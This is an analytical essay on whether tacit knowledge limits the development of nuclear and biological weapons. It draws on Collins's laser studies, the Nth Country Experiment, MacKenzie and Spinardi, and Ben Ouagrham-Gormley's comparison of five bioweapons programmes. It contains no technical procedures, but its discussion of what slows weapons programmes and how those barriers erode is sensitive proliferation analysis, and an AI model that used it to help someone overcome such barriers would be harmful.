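# Tacit knowledge barriers in nuclear and biological weapons development

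## Tacit knowledge and the view that written knowledge is enough

Building a nuclear or biological weapon takes materials, equipment, money and knowledge. Much of the knowledge is in libraries and on the internet. Analysts who study the spread of these weapons disagree about how much is missing from those written sources and whether a new government or group can manage without it. According to the materials-first view, access to materials, equipment and published information determines who can build a weapon. Critics of this view argue that much of the necessary knowledge is held by skilled people and the organisations that employ them, and that outsiders have great trouble acquiring it. The critics' main works are Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's article *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Kathleen Vogel's book *Phantom Menace or Looming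 Danger?* (2013) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014).

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, store and copy without meeting, such as the contents of a blueprint, journal article or computer file. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that people learn through practice and personal contact, and that nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Much of the later argument depends on whether it can be written down. Both definitions follow MacKenzie and Spinardi, as quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007).

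The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of a cyclist who knows how to keep her balance but cannot explain how, and who may ride perfectly well while holding a wrong theory of it. The same is true of less physical skills. A medical student can memorise the symptoms of every disease and still be unable to diagnose one until she has practised at the bedside under a teacher. Polanyi accepts that instruction helps, but he argues that it leaves a gap the pupil must close by her own effort, discovering something the teacher was unable to tell her. He later summarised the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, traces Polanyi's interest to his fear of state control of science,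 since governments would have reason to leave scientists alone if the knowledge behind research were too personal for a state to possess. This political motive is some reason to want evidence beyond Polanyi's own examples.

### The laser builders

Harry Collins, a sociologist at the University of Bath, looked for such evidence in physics laboratories. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) follows the spread of the TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. The laser cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for parts that any laser laboratory would have, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached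 Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and plenty had been published by then. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had sent or received staff, and many went back for more help after a first failure. Collins twice heard of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one. One group made what it took to be an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

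Some of this was ordinary secrecy between competitors. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Openness did not solve the problem either, because the people with working lasers did not know which features mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that believed this found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

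Collins chose a new, hands-on field because tacit knowledge would be easy to see there, and he calls that field untypical of science as a whole. He also does not rule out that a laboratory could reinvent the laser without help, and on this point he mentions that one British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version.

### Knowledge that could be written down, and knowledge that resists it

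Collins later decided that his early work had conflated several kinds of tacit knowledge, and he separated them in his 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could put into words but has not, perhaps because it is secret or because they did not realize the other person needed telling. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living and working among people who share it; Collins's example is a master baker's sense of how far a loaf can differ from the ideal and still be acceptable. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, he argues that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds, but that present science offers no way to spell out the collective kind. He adds that much of what the TEA-laser builders had to learn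 in person was relational.

The most famous case of tacit knowledge in modern physics consists largely of things that someone could have written down. If the knowledge missing from a weapons programme is also relational, the barrier lasts only while those who have it stay quiet or nobody asks them the right question. A memoir, a thorough manual or a patient interviewer can gradually weaken it. If the missing knowledge is collective, even a complete archive will not supply it, and the newcomer has to join or build a community of practitioners. The two kinds are hard to tell apart from outside, because someone who lacks either finds only that the apparatus fails and that a visit helps. A long delay in a weapons programme is therefore evidence that some knowledge was missing, but not of which kind.

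Skills that are hard to learn from publications can still spread through shared work. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2001) describes a measurement on sapphire crystals that a Moscow group had reported for about 20 years and that no Western laboratory could match. Physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow scientist worked in Glasgow for a week later that year and another in 1999. At the end of the last visit, after about three weeks of shared work in total, the measurement succeeded. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. Tacit knowledge explains only part of the delay, since Western physicists also doubted the Russian results and suspected that the Russians had special crystals.

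A difficult procedure can become routine through teaching. Collins lists other ways: people explain what they had not thought to mention, scientists come to understand what experimenters were doing by habit, or somebody builds the procedure into equipment that is simple to operate. The result of the last is a black box, a tool or technique that works for users who do not understand how it works. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA. In its early days, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the reaction work. Laboratories now buy a machine and train people to use it.

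Deskilling is the broader process in which new tools let less skilled people do work that once needed experts. The New Atlantis' *Could Terrorists Exploit Synthetic Biology?* describes a disagreement over whether synthesis of whole viral genomes will become routine, as PCR did. Some scholars expect the need for tacit knowledge to decline until non-experts can do the work, while sceptics say it still requires years of laboratory experience and several kinds of expertise at once. Revill and Jefferson take a middle position, arguing that changes in information and communications technology have partly eroded some of the tacit knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In all such examples, a black box covers only the step it packages, and the user still has to choose the steps, combine them and notice when the result is wrong.

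### The materials-first view

For nuclear weapons, this view starts from the fact that the basic physics has been public since the 1940s, while fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction, is scarce. International controls centre on fissile material because it is also expensive to make and possible to count. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, testified in 1945 that the "big secret" was that the bomb had gone off at all, which the whole world learned that August. Burr (2003), who quotes Groves in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

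The experiment in Burr's title is the best single piece of evidence that written knowledge is enough. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, has collected what is public about it. In the spring of 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a "credible nuclear weapons design" from unclassified sources. Both had recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work. Officials wanted to know how hard this would be for an "Nth country", the next state to try for a bomb. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson and Selden submitted a final design for a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. The laboratory had planned on one year, but the project took three, mostly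 part-time, and about three person-years of work.

The same report estimated that the Nth country would have to spend about $60 million on a plant to produce fissile material, then $10 million a year to run it with a staff of several hundred. The experiment's design work used three physicists and a library, and this contrast explains why people conclude from it that material is the main barrier. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was fissile material, not scientific know-how. But the plant's several hundred employees would need skills of their own, so the material barrier is partly a skills barrier. Carrigan makes a similar point, warning that people with nuclear knowledge can make more material even if the outside supply stops.

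The government has kept secret its detailed conclusions about how good the design was. Dobson and Selden believed that their weapon would work without a test. After their last briefing, James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, told them it would have made a "pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, is unconvinced. He points to a critique that two Livermore scientists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, attached to the report. They wrote that the laboratory's calculations, which used computer codes the team did not have, disagreed with two of the team's figures, and that confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Wellerstein concludes that there is no evidence the design was a success, and guesses that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Documents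 that the National Security Archive has since published somewhat weaken his case, because in them Frank tells officials that the experiment succeeded, though he gives no public detail of what he meant by success.

The trial was also easier than "from unclassified sources" suggests. According to Nautilus, the team described each test it wanted to run in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. A real Nth country would have had to get those results from its own experiments. The laboratory did try to avoid teaching the physicists by accident. It kept them apart from its weapons staff and made them communicate with the supervising committee only on paper, so that nobody could give them hints through facial expressions. When officials asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not, and placed these three in the top quartile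 of American physics PhDs.

Most importantly, the physicists never built the device. Dobson and Selden said the final report had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make it, but no shop tried, and Wellerstein considers it obvious that a design on paper is a long way from a weapon. Frank himself told audiences that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that transferring knowledge and understanding was much harder. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secrecy about design offers little protection against able physicists with a few years to work, but it did not test the materials-first view's larger claim about who can build a weapon.

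The number of nuclear powers doesn't settle the question either. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there could be 15 or 20 by the 1970s. There are nine today, not counting South Africa, which built weapons and then dismantled them. Controls on material, the difficulty of acquiring the skills, and the fact that many capable states never tried could each explain the shortfall.

The materials-first view implies that biological weapons should be easier to develop than nuclear ones. Nothing in biology is as scarce as fissile material, most of the equipment has ordinary medical or industrial uses, the research is published, and the price of reading and writing DNA has fallen steeply since the early 2000s. James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, told a Senate committee in April 2013 that biological and chemical materials and technologies move easily in a global economy, as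 do the people with the expertise to use them. If materials and information are the only barriers, little prevents a determined group from building a weapon, and an attack is mainly a matter of time.

In December 2008, the US government's Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism published a threat assessment. The commission judged that, unless the world acted urgently, it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013, and that the weapon was more likely to be biological than nuclear. Its chairman, Bob Graham, said in *Statement of Senator Bob Graham* that the forecast also covered chemical and radiological weapons. Henry Sokolski, a member of the commission, criticised the prediction, as the Arms Control Association reported, but the commission repeated it in a 2010 follow-up report.

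No terrorist attack had caused mass casualties with any of these weapons by the end of 2013. Letters containing the toxin ricin were mailed to President Obama and other US officials that spring, but killed nobody. The US government attributed the worst chemical attack of the period, with sarin near Damascus in August 2013, to the Syrian state. The absence of a terrorist attack does not refute a forecast of "more likely than not", particularly one with an "unless" attached, and perhaps no group with the means wanted to try. But critics of the materials-first view would have expected five years without such an attack, and its supporters have to explain why none occurred.

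### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is partly about how much of the necessary knowledge is tacit. The Nth Country team got a long way toward a weapon design using published literature. People who think design is the hard part see this as evidence that written knowledge is enough, while those who think the hard part is turning a design into a working weapon do not.

Newcomers can sometimes recreate tacit knowledge without teachers. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers, who had ample information about centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, lost a significant number of them to a fault they could not explain. They eventually traced it, by trial and error, to a small detail of how the technicians worked during assembly. The fault probably delayed them by some weeks. Dennis generalises from the nuclear cases that a lack of tacit knowledge seldom stops a programme, but leads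 to more early failures, higher costs and longer delays. This is less reassuring about states than about small groups in hiding, because a state may be able to keep going through ten years of mistakes and a small group probably cannot.

PCR is the standard example of a new tool that replaced skill, at least for one step. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* argues that people who extend this example to artificial intelligence overrate explicit knowledge and underrate both tacit knowledge and the work of fitting the stages of a weapons programme together.

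## MacKenzie and Spinardi on nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) examined whether written knowledge is enough to make a nuclear weapon or whether skill and judgement matter as much. If written knowledge is enough, a country with fissile material and detailed drawings should find the rest fairly easy. If skill and judgement matter as much, the drawings should save less work than expected, each new programme should have to relearn much of what earlier ones knew, and an attempted copy may differ from the original. The two researchers studied the wartime American project, interviewed weapons designers and compared the histories of later programmes. MacKenzie later reprinted the article as a chapter in *Knowing Machines*.

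### Wartime Los Alamos

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in New Mexico in 1943 to design the atomic bomb, physicists already had the main idea. Robert Serber explained it to the first recruits in five lectures that April. Some leading physicists thought little work remained except producing the fissile material, which was mostly the job of others. Eugene Wigner warned Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because putting the bomb together would be "easy and obvious". J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could probably solve the design problems. John Manley's first plan for the laboratory, that autumn, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries.

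Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site, but much came from practical jobs that the physicists had expected to be simple. For instance, they had planned to buy one major component from the military but ended up designing most of it themselves. Even the theorists struggled when the work moved outside nuclear physics, until Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on fluid flow, gave them a physical feel for the problem. The laboratory had begun as something like a large university physics department, but it became an organisation of specialists with narrow tasks.

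The forecasts were clearly wrong, but the missing knowledge was not necessarily tacit. The worst crisis came in 1944, when plutonium from the new reactors turned out to differ from the tiny laboratory samples and the team had to abandon one of its designs. Once somebody had measured this difference, anyone could write it down. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering. They doubt this explanation, but call their conclusion tentative because historians of the project had not been asking this question.

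### The designers' judgement

Between 1989 and 1991, MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore. The two sociologists had no security clearance and kept to unclassified matters. By then the designers had some of the world's fastest computers and programs of between 100,000 and a million lines, so if anyone had made their design expertise explicit, they should have.

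The designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed said that computer programs had not replaced their judgement. Even the best programs left out "major pieces of physics", and a prediction counted as "pretty good" if the explosion's yield came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. Designers needed judgement to know when to trust a program, and they acquired it by working beside senior colleagues and seeing their own predictions tested. One designer had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but found the subject "too dynamic". A newcomer with a suitable physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee put the number of good designers in the United States at about fifty, and another put it at about seventy.

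Factories also depended on designers' judgement. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers received 150 to 200 requests a month for each weapon system, asking them to decide whether a nick or scratch on a component mattered.

This testimony may be biased, because many people at the laboratories opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and a designer who says that judgement comes from testing is also giving a reason to keep testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves. They answer that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim that programs were enough, though they might have gained from doing so. This is a fair reply on the question of motive. The three-year testing moratorium that began in 1958 also gives the designers some support. Confidence in the programs rose during the moratorium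 as some senior staff left, but when testing resumed, one explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected many of their weapons.

A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on small, sophisticated weapons with narrow margins for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that larger and simpler weapons have wider margins. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what an advanced arsenal needs than of what a new nuclear state needs.

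### Copies that took longer than the original

MacKenzie and Spinardi put together approximate dates for each programme. Those for the first five countries to test are the most reliable.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years taken | Tried to copy an earlier weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes |
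| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No evidence of it |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No evidence of it |

The Soviet bomb project is the closest historical case to a test of explicit knowledge alone. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the American bomb. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided that copying it was safer than continuing with his own team's design. When he asked for 70 people, officials questioned why he needed so many, but the work eventually required many times that number. By his account, the stolen papers did little to reduce the experimental work, and his scientists had to repeat all the calculations. Mass production was the hardest part, and in 1948 the project brought in an experienced mechanical engineer, General N. L. Dukhov, to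 run the engineering. Khariton had some reason to play down the spies' contribution, since they would otherwise get the credit. But the project's four-year duration and Stalin's willingness to spend whatever it took are not in dispute.

Britain had experienced people as well as information, because more than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they compiled a "working manual" from memory. Fuchs was especially useful because his spying, still undetected, had kept his memory fresh. The team hoped to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". A 1944 plan allowed for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons alone. The veterans could list the parts of the bomb and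 explain its principle, but they had not seen every part of the work, and they often did not know how to make what they could describe. They solved some of the problems only in the last months before the test.

The British team also ended up with a different bomb from the one dropped on Nagasaki. William Penney, the project's leader, changed the design in 1950, and the team changed it again in 1951. MacKenzie and Spinardi treat the difference as a sign of how hard copying is, but it is weak evidence. The first change was made because the British thought a bomber should not take off with a fully assembled weapon on board, and the Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground. That safety rule would have forced even a team with perfect skills to change the design. The team's long struggle to make components it understood in principle is better evidence.

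China had the least help with design. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype in 1957 but broke the promise. The Chinese remembered the visiting Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak", although the designers left behind some shredded but still legible papers when they went home in 1960. The whole Chinese effort took several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants with basic training in finding and refining uranium.

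### What the dates can and cannot show

Every programme in the table had to produce its own fissile material as well as design a weapon, and nobody knows how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The programmes also differed in urgency and budget, and Britain's had to compete with other parts of the government for skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore refuse to draw any conclusion about how many years it takes to design a nuclear weapon.

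Livermore's early record partly separates the effect of missing tacit knowledge from that of scarce fissile material, because the laboratory could draw on the American stock. When it opened in September 1952, its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's documents, but few of them had designed a weapon, and relations between the two laboratories were bad. Its first two tests, in spring 1953, failed, and the first left the tower that held the bomb standing. A third test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected explosion, and the laboratory had no success until March 1955. These failures suggest a shortage of tacit knowledge, since Livermore had plenty of documents and material, but they could also have come from its deliberate choice not to copy Los Alamos, because people who try something new can expect failures whatever their skills.

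Foreign programmes did better at the first attempt. As far as anyone could tell in 1995, every country's first test had worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view, in which skills pass only from person to person, since the Soviet Union, France and China all succeeded without much contact with experienced designers. These successes don't show that the work was easy, because fissile material cost so much more than design that programmes had good reason to rehearse thoroughly before using any, and the rehearsals took large staffs. The French project employed more than 750 people in 1957, excluding plutonium production, and three times as many two years later.

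Later developers also knew that a bomb was possible. They could learn from an official American history, published in 1945, which general approaches had succeeded, so they could concentrate on fewer. French officials concluded from Britain's test that a country did not have to be a superpower to build a bomb. This knowledge should have made later programmes faster, which makes their slowness more striking. People are also unlikely to forget this kind of knowledge.

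The hydrogen bomb fits the argument less well. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen bomb test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five and China three. Only France took longer, at eight years. The designers also had more confidence in explicit knowledge for this step. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that tacit knowledge probably matters most for a country's first atomic weapon.

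### Iraq and equipment off the shelf

A country starting a nuclear weapons programme in the 1970s could buy computers and instruments that Los Alamos had to invent, and this equipment did much of what had once required skill. Iraq's programme, which international inspectors examined in unusual detail after the 1991 Gulf War, was a test of how far this helps. The programme had money, political priority and a fairly large technical workforce. Its staff had searched the open literature thoroughly, obtained relevant computer programs and bought specialised equipment from companies in six Western countries and Japan.

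After about fifteen years, Iraq still had no nuclear weapon. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, its weakness was a lack of skilled personnel, which slowed both weapon design and the production of fissile material. The Iraqis had produced at least five designs, but none was practical. David Dorn, an American weapons designer, judged them "all primitive", though each improved on the one before.

Other causes contributed. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which pushed the programme towards a harder way of making fissile material, and Western governments intercepted some purchases. Experts disagreed about how close Iraq was to a bomb in 1991. Equipment and literature did not make up for people's inexperience within fifteen years, though they might have with more time.

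Iraq also wanted a weapon small enough for a missile, and a group willing to accept a cruder weapon might need less skill. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that anyone who obtained fissile material could make a crude weapon from easily bought materials. Teller dismissed the idea as a myth. Taylor later co-authored a more cautious analysis, which still concluded that a terrorist group could do it, but only with experts in several fields and people with practical experience of the work. Nobody is known to have tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule out a low-skill route. The Nth Country Experiment does not settle the question either, because its three physicists produced only a paper design.

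MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that relevant skills exist outside weapons programmes, in nuclear power, electronics and conventional arms. South Africa's engineers, for example, became more capable through foreign cooperation on nuclear power that had no direct link to its bomb. This concession matters more for states, because a country with these industries can start with much of the tacit knowledge it needs.

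### Uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be uninvented, in an "important (though qualified) sense". The common view is that they cannot be, and a group of American scholars wrote, "The atomic fire cannot be extinguished." Books and drawings would survive, but skills decay without practice. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the people who knew how to do the work would be gone, and making the weapons again would be closer to reinventing them than to copying them.

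MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim that a long halt in weapons work would make nuclear weapons impossible, or that such a halt is likely, and they do not discuss whether it would be desirable. They compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down without stopping them. In a disarmed world with good inspection, inspectors might detect a slow rebuilding effort before it succeeded. They also think that uninvention would require fissile material to be controlled and governments to stop wanting the weapons. Loss of skill alone would do little to hinder a state with a civilian nuclear industry and a strong motive.

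The article also describes an accidental version, in which the existing powers keep their weapons but stop testing and designing them. Designers who had experienced a test would gradually retire, and successors without that experience would have to judge whether an ageing weapon still worked. This has partly happened, because the United States has not tested a weapon since 1992.

Fogbank, a classified material in some American warheads, became the best-known example of such a loss. In the early 1990s, the United States closed the plant that made it, but later needed more to refurbish the W76, a submarine missile warhead. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex, lacked the knowledge, expertise and facilities to make Fogbank, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO. The problems cost $69 million and delayed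 the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it admitted only that the retirement of experienced staff had "further complicated" the job. The Center itself blamed bad management, and GAO supplied plenty of evidence for that. A new plant opened about a year late, and managers failed to use a pilot plant as planned. The statement also quotes an auditors' finding that the agency had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, so some of the lost knowledge was explicit and could have been written down. The agency was making Fogbank again by 2008, and said that the new material was at least as good as the old. Losing this one skill delayed an institution with money, laboratories and a continuing weapons programme by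 about a year.

### Disarmament and the passing on of skill

Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, extends the argument from skills to the whole system that keeps a country nuclear-armed, including its factories, organisations and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for. He treats irreversibility as a matter of degree. A state that only dismantles its warheads could rebuild quickly, while one that has also closed its plants, dispersed its experts and stopped thinking of itself as a nuclear power would find it much harder. No process can guarantee that a determined state will never rebuild.

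Since no established nuclear power has disarmed, Ritchie looks at what happened to the American nuclear weapons complex after the Cold War. His clearest example is nuclear testing. A 1993 presidential directive required the government to be able to test again within two to three years, and the laboratories ran exercises and kept a list of retired staff they could call on. But John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote in 2016 that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". A year later, the Department of Energy gave a more optimistic estimate of six to ten months for a simple test and up to three years for one with full instruments. Neither view has been checked in practice. If Hopkins is closer to the truth, a rich state lost much of its ability to test within a generation even though its policy was to keep it, and Ritchie's doubt that disarmed states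 could stay ready to rebuild at short notice is reasonable.

The government also funded a large programme of experiments and computer simulation as a substitute for testing. In a 2012 study that Ritchie cites, Benjamin Sims, of Los Alamos, and Christopher Henke describe this programme as a kind of repair. They say the laboratories had to continually renew and revise their knowledge just to keep the existing warheads in much the same state.

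Israel has repeatedly tried to eliminate Iran's nuclear expertise by force. Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?* describes the most extensive attempt, an operation in June 2025 that ran alongside Israeli air strikes. According to the article, the effect is unlikely to last because other scientists survive in hiding, universities train replacements and Russia could supply expertise. If tacit knowledge matters, killing experienced people does more damage than destroying documents, but people in a large programme have usually passed their skills on to many others.

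Tacit knowledge is also a problem for laboratories that want to keep the skills they have. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026) describes how the laboratory trains staff for its current work, which includes the first new American warhead in nearly 30 years. New designers can take a three-year course of up to 20 hours a week. Another team has recorded more than 100 videos of experts, many of them close to retirement. Staff can also use an AI system to search more than two million classified documents, which would have taken one person an estimated 2,000 years to catalogue.

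These methods make explicit knowledge easier to find, and the videos may capture things that experts never thought to write down. They do not yet seem to have shortened the apprenticeship much. Leslie Sherrill, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says that people in weapons design still need five to ten years to become truly productive, which is about what designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi more than three decades earlier.

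## Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on biological weapons programmes

MacKenzie and Spinardi could not fully separate the difficulty of learning to make a nuclear weapon from the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Knowledge and materials are easier to separate for biological weapons, because a government can buy most of what it needs. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, an economist by training who teaches at George Mason University, argues that biological programmes with money and trained staff did not succeed quickly, as they should have if the materials-first view were right. She first made the case in *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), an article in *International Security*. Her 2014 book of the same title compares five programmes and draws on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. Adalja (2015) points out in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* that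 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers large-scale production possible, but likely only in certain settings.

### Three beliefs about biological weapons

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the exaggerated fear of biological weapons to three beliefs. The first is that they must be cheap and easy to make because the materials are available. She thinks analysts have borrowed this reasoning from nuclear weapons and assumed that if materials are plentiful, there is no other obstacle. In her view, the difficulty comes after the materials are acquired, because living organisms are much less predictable than metals and people need long practice to work with them. The second belief is that knowledge travels freely in documents, so that a reader can repeat what the writer did. The third is that new tools are black boxes that anyone can use, and that biotechnology is therefore deskilling weapons work. Analysts who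 accept all three will base a threat assessment on what a country or group has bought and pay little attention to its people's skills.

Even expert biologists needed years to learn weapons work. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. Experienced weapons scientists from another institute trained them, and they still needed about five years. Veterans of the American programme, which had started with no such experience, told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Americans were recalling when they felt confident, which may have been long after their first results.

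She also asked veterans of both programmes whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon. At first they said it would be easy, but when she asked them to go through the work stage by stage, they kept thinking of more skills and people the group would need, and became much less sure. Her questions may have led them towards her own view. But their first answer is a reason to doubt that they were exaggerating how special their skills were, and it fits Polanyi's point that skilled people cannot fully describe what they know.

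In 2012 *Nature* and *Science* published two papers on H5N1 bird flu. A US government advisory board had at first moved to halt publication, and much of the alarm came from the belief that terrorists could recreate an altered virus by reading the papers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied, as Philip Egert recounts in Eden, Egert and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (2016), that one of the studies had taken ten years of preparation and four of research. A large team of scientists and technicians had worked on it in one place, and their article was eight pages long. The board changed its mind after flu researchers gave more details of the work at a World Health Organization meeting.

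These fourteen years are good evidence that an untrained reader could not repeat the experiment. They are weaker evidence about experienced virologists, because later teams can skip choices that the first team had to make. Nobody has measured how much time this would save for H5N1.

### How organisation affects tacit knowledge

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's framework is a set of conditions that help people build up and share tacit knowledge, or cause them to lose it. The internal conditions are how the programme divides work, how managers treat staff, and whether specialists from different fields trust each other and share a technical language. The external conditions include foreign help, the priority leaders give the programme, its funding and its location.

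External conditions affect a programme largely through its internal ones. Foreign help is useless if the staff do not yet know enough to absorb it. High political priority brings money, but it can also bring leaders who set impossible goals and punish failure. Frightened scientists then report false results that their colleagues cannot build on. Unsteady funding breaks up teams before they have learned much. This is especially damaging because some of the knowledge is communal, meaning that no single member of the team has all of it. A government that hires one veteran therefore gets only part of what the team knew.

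A good manager can protect a programme from some of this. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's example is General Groves of the Manhattan Project, who kept the support of political leaders by keeping them informed about what the scientists could and could not do. She argues that the American biological weapons programme had nobody in this role and that its projects stopped and started as a result.

### Five programmes compared

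The sums below are the book's estimates. They cover different decades, so they are only a rough guide.

| Programme | Resources | Organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About $700 million over 27 years, with scientists from leading universities | Fairly open exchange among scientists, but about a dozen agencies making decisions, repeated reorganisations and low priority | A small arsenal of bombs that did not satisfy the military |
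| Soviet Union | About $35 billion over some 60 years; hundreds of facilities | Strict secrecy, distant sites, political overseers and few links between institutes | Several working weapons, but none from the genetic engineering work of its last two decades |
| Iraq | More than $80 million in the last five of 20 years; about 100 people | Political loyalty counted for more than skill, and staff feared punishment | Ineffective bombs |
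| South Africa | More than $30 million over 12 years | Free of political control, but its director used resources for personal gain | Poisons for assassinations; no mass-casualty weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | About $10 million over six years | Mostly novices, under a violent leadership | Failure at every stage |

The comparison between the United States and the Soviet Union is the most useful, because both had plenty of scientists and money. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the Soviet programme started 20 years earlier, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved about the same results. Access to materials does not easily explain this. The three smaller programmes are harder to interpret because they were badly organised but also had the least money and experience, and the framework does not show how much each factor contributed.

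Some of the better evidence comes from programmes that moved their own work. Both superpowers suffered long delays and repeated failures when they transferred development or production between sites. Aum Shinrikyo had similar trouble on a small scale when it moved from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. All three presumably still had their own documents, so a lack of explicit knowledge doesn't obviously explain these problems. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former Soviet production facility in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough, because the skills came from the staff's accumulated experience.

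Evidence about the Soviet programme is incomplete. According to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed only about a dozen of the programme's former scientists over roughly a decade. Russia kept its archives and most important facilities closed, and made it a crime to reveal information about the programme. Soviet scientists also knew little about each other's work, so a witness who says a project failed may not have known about a success elsewhere.

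### Secrecy and the Biological Weapons Convention

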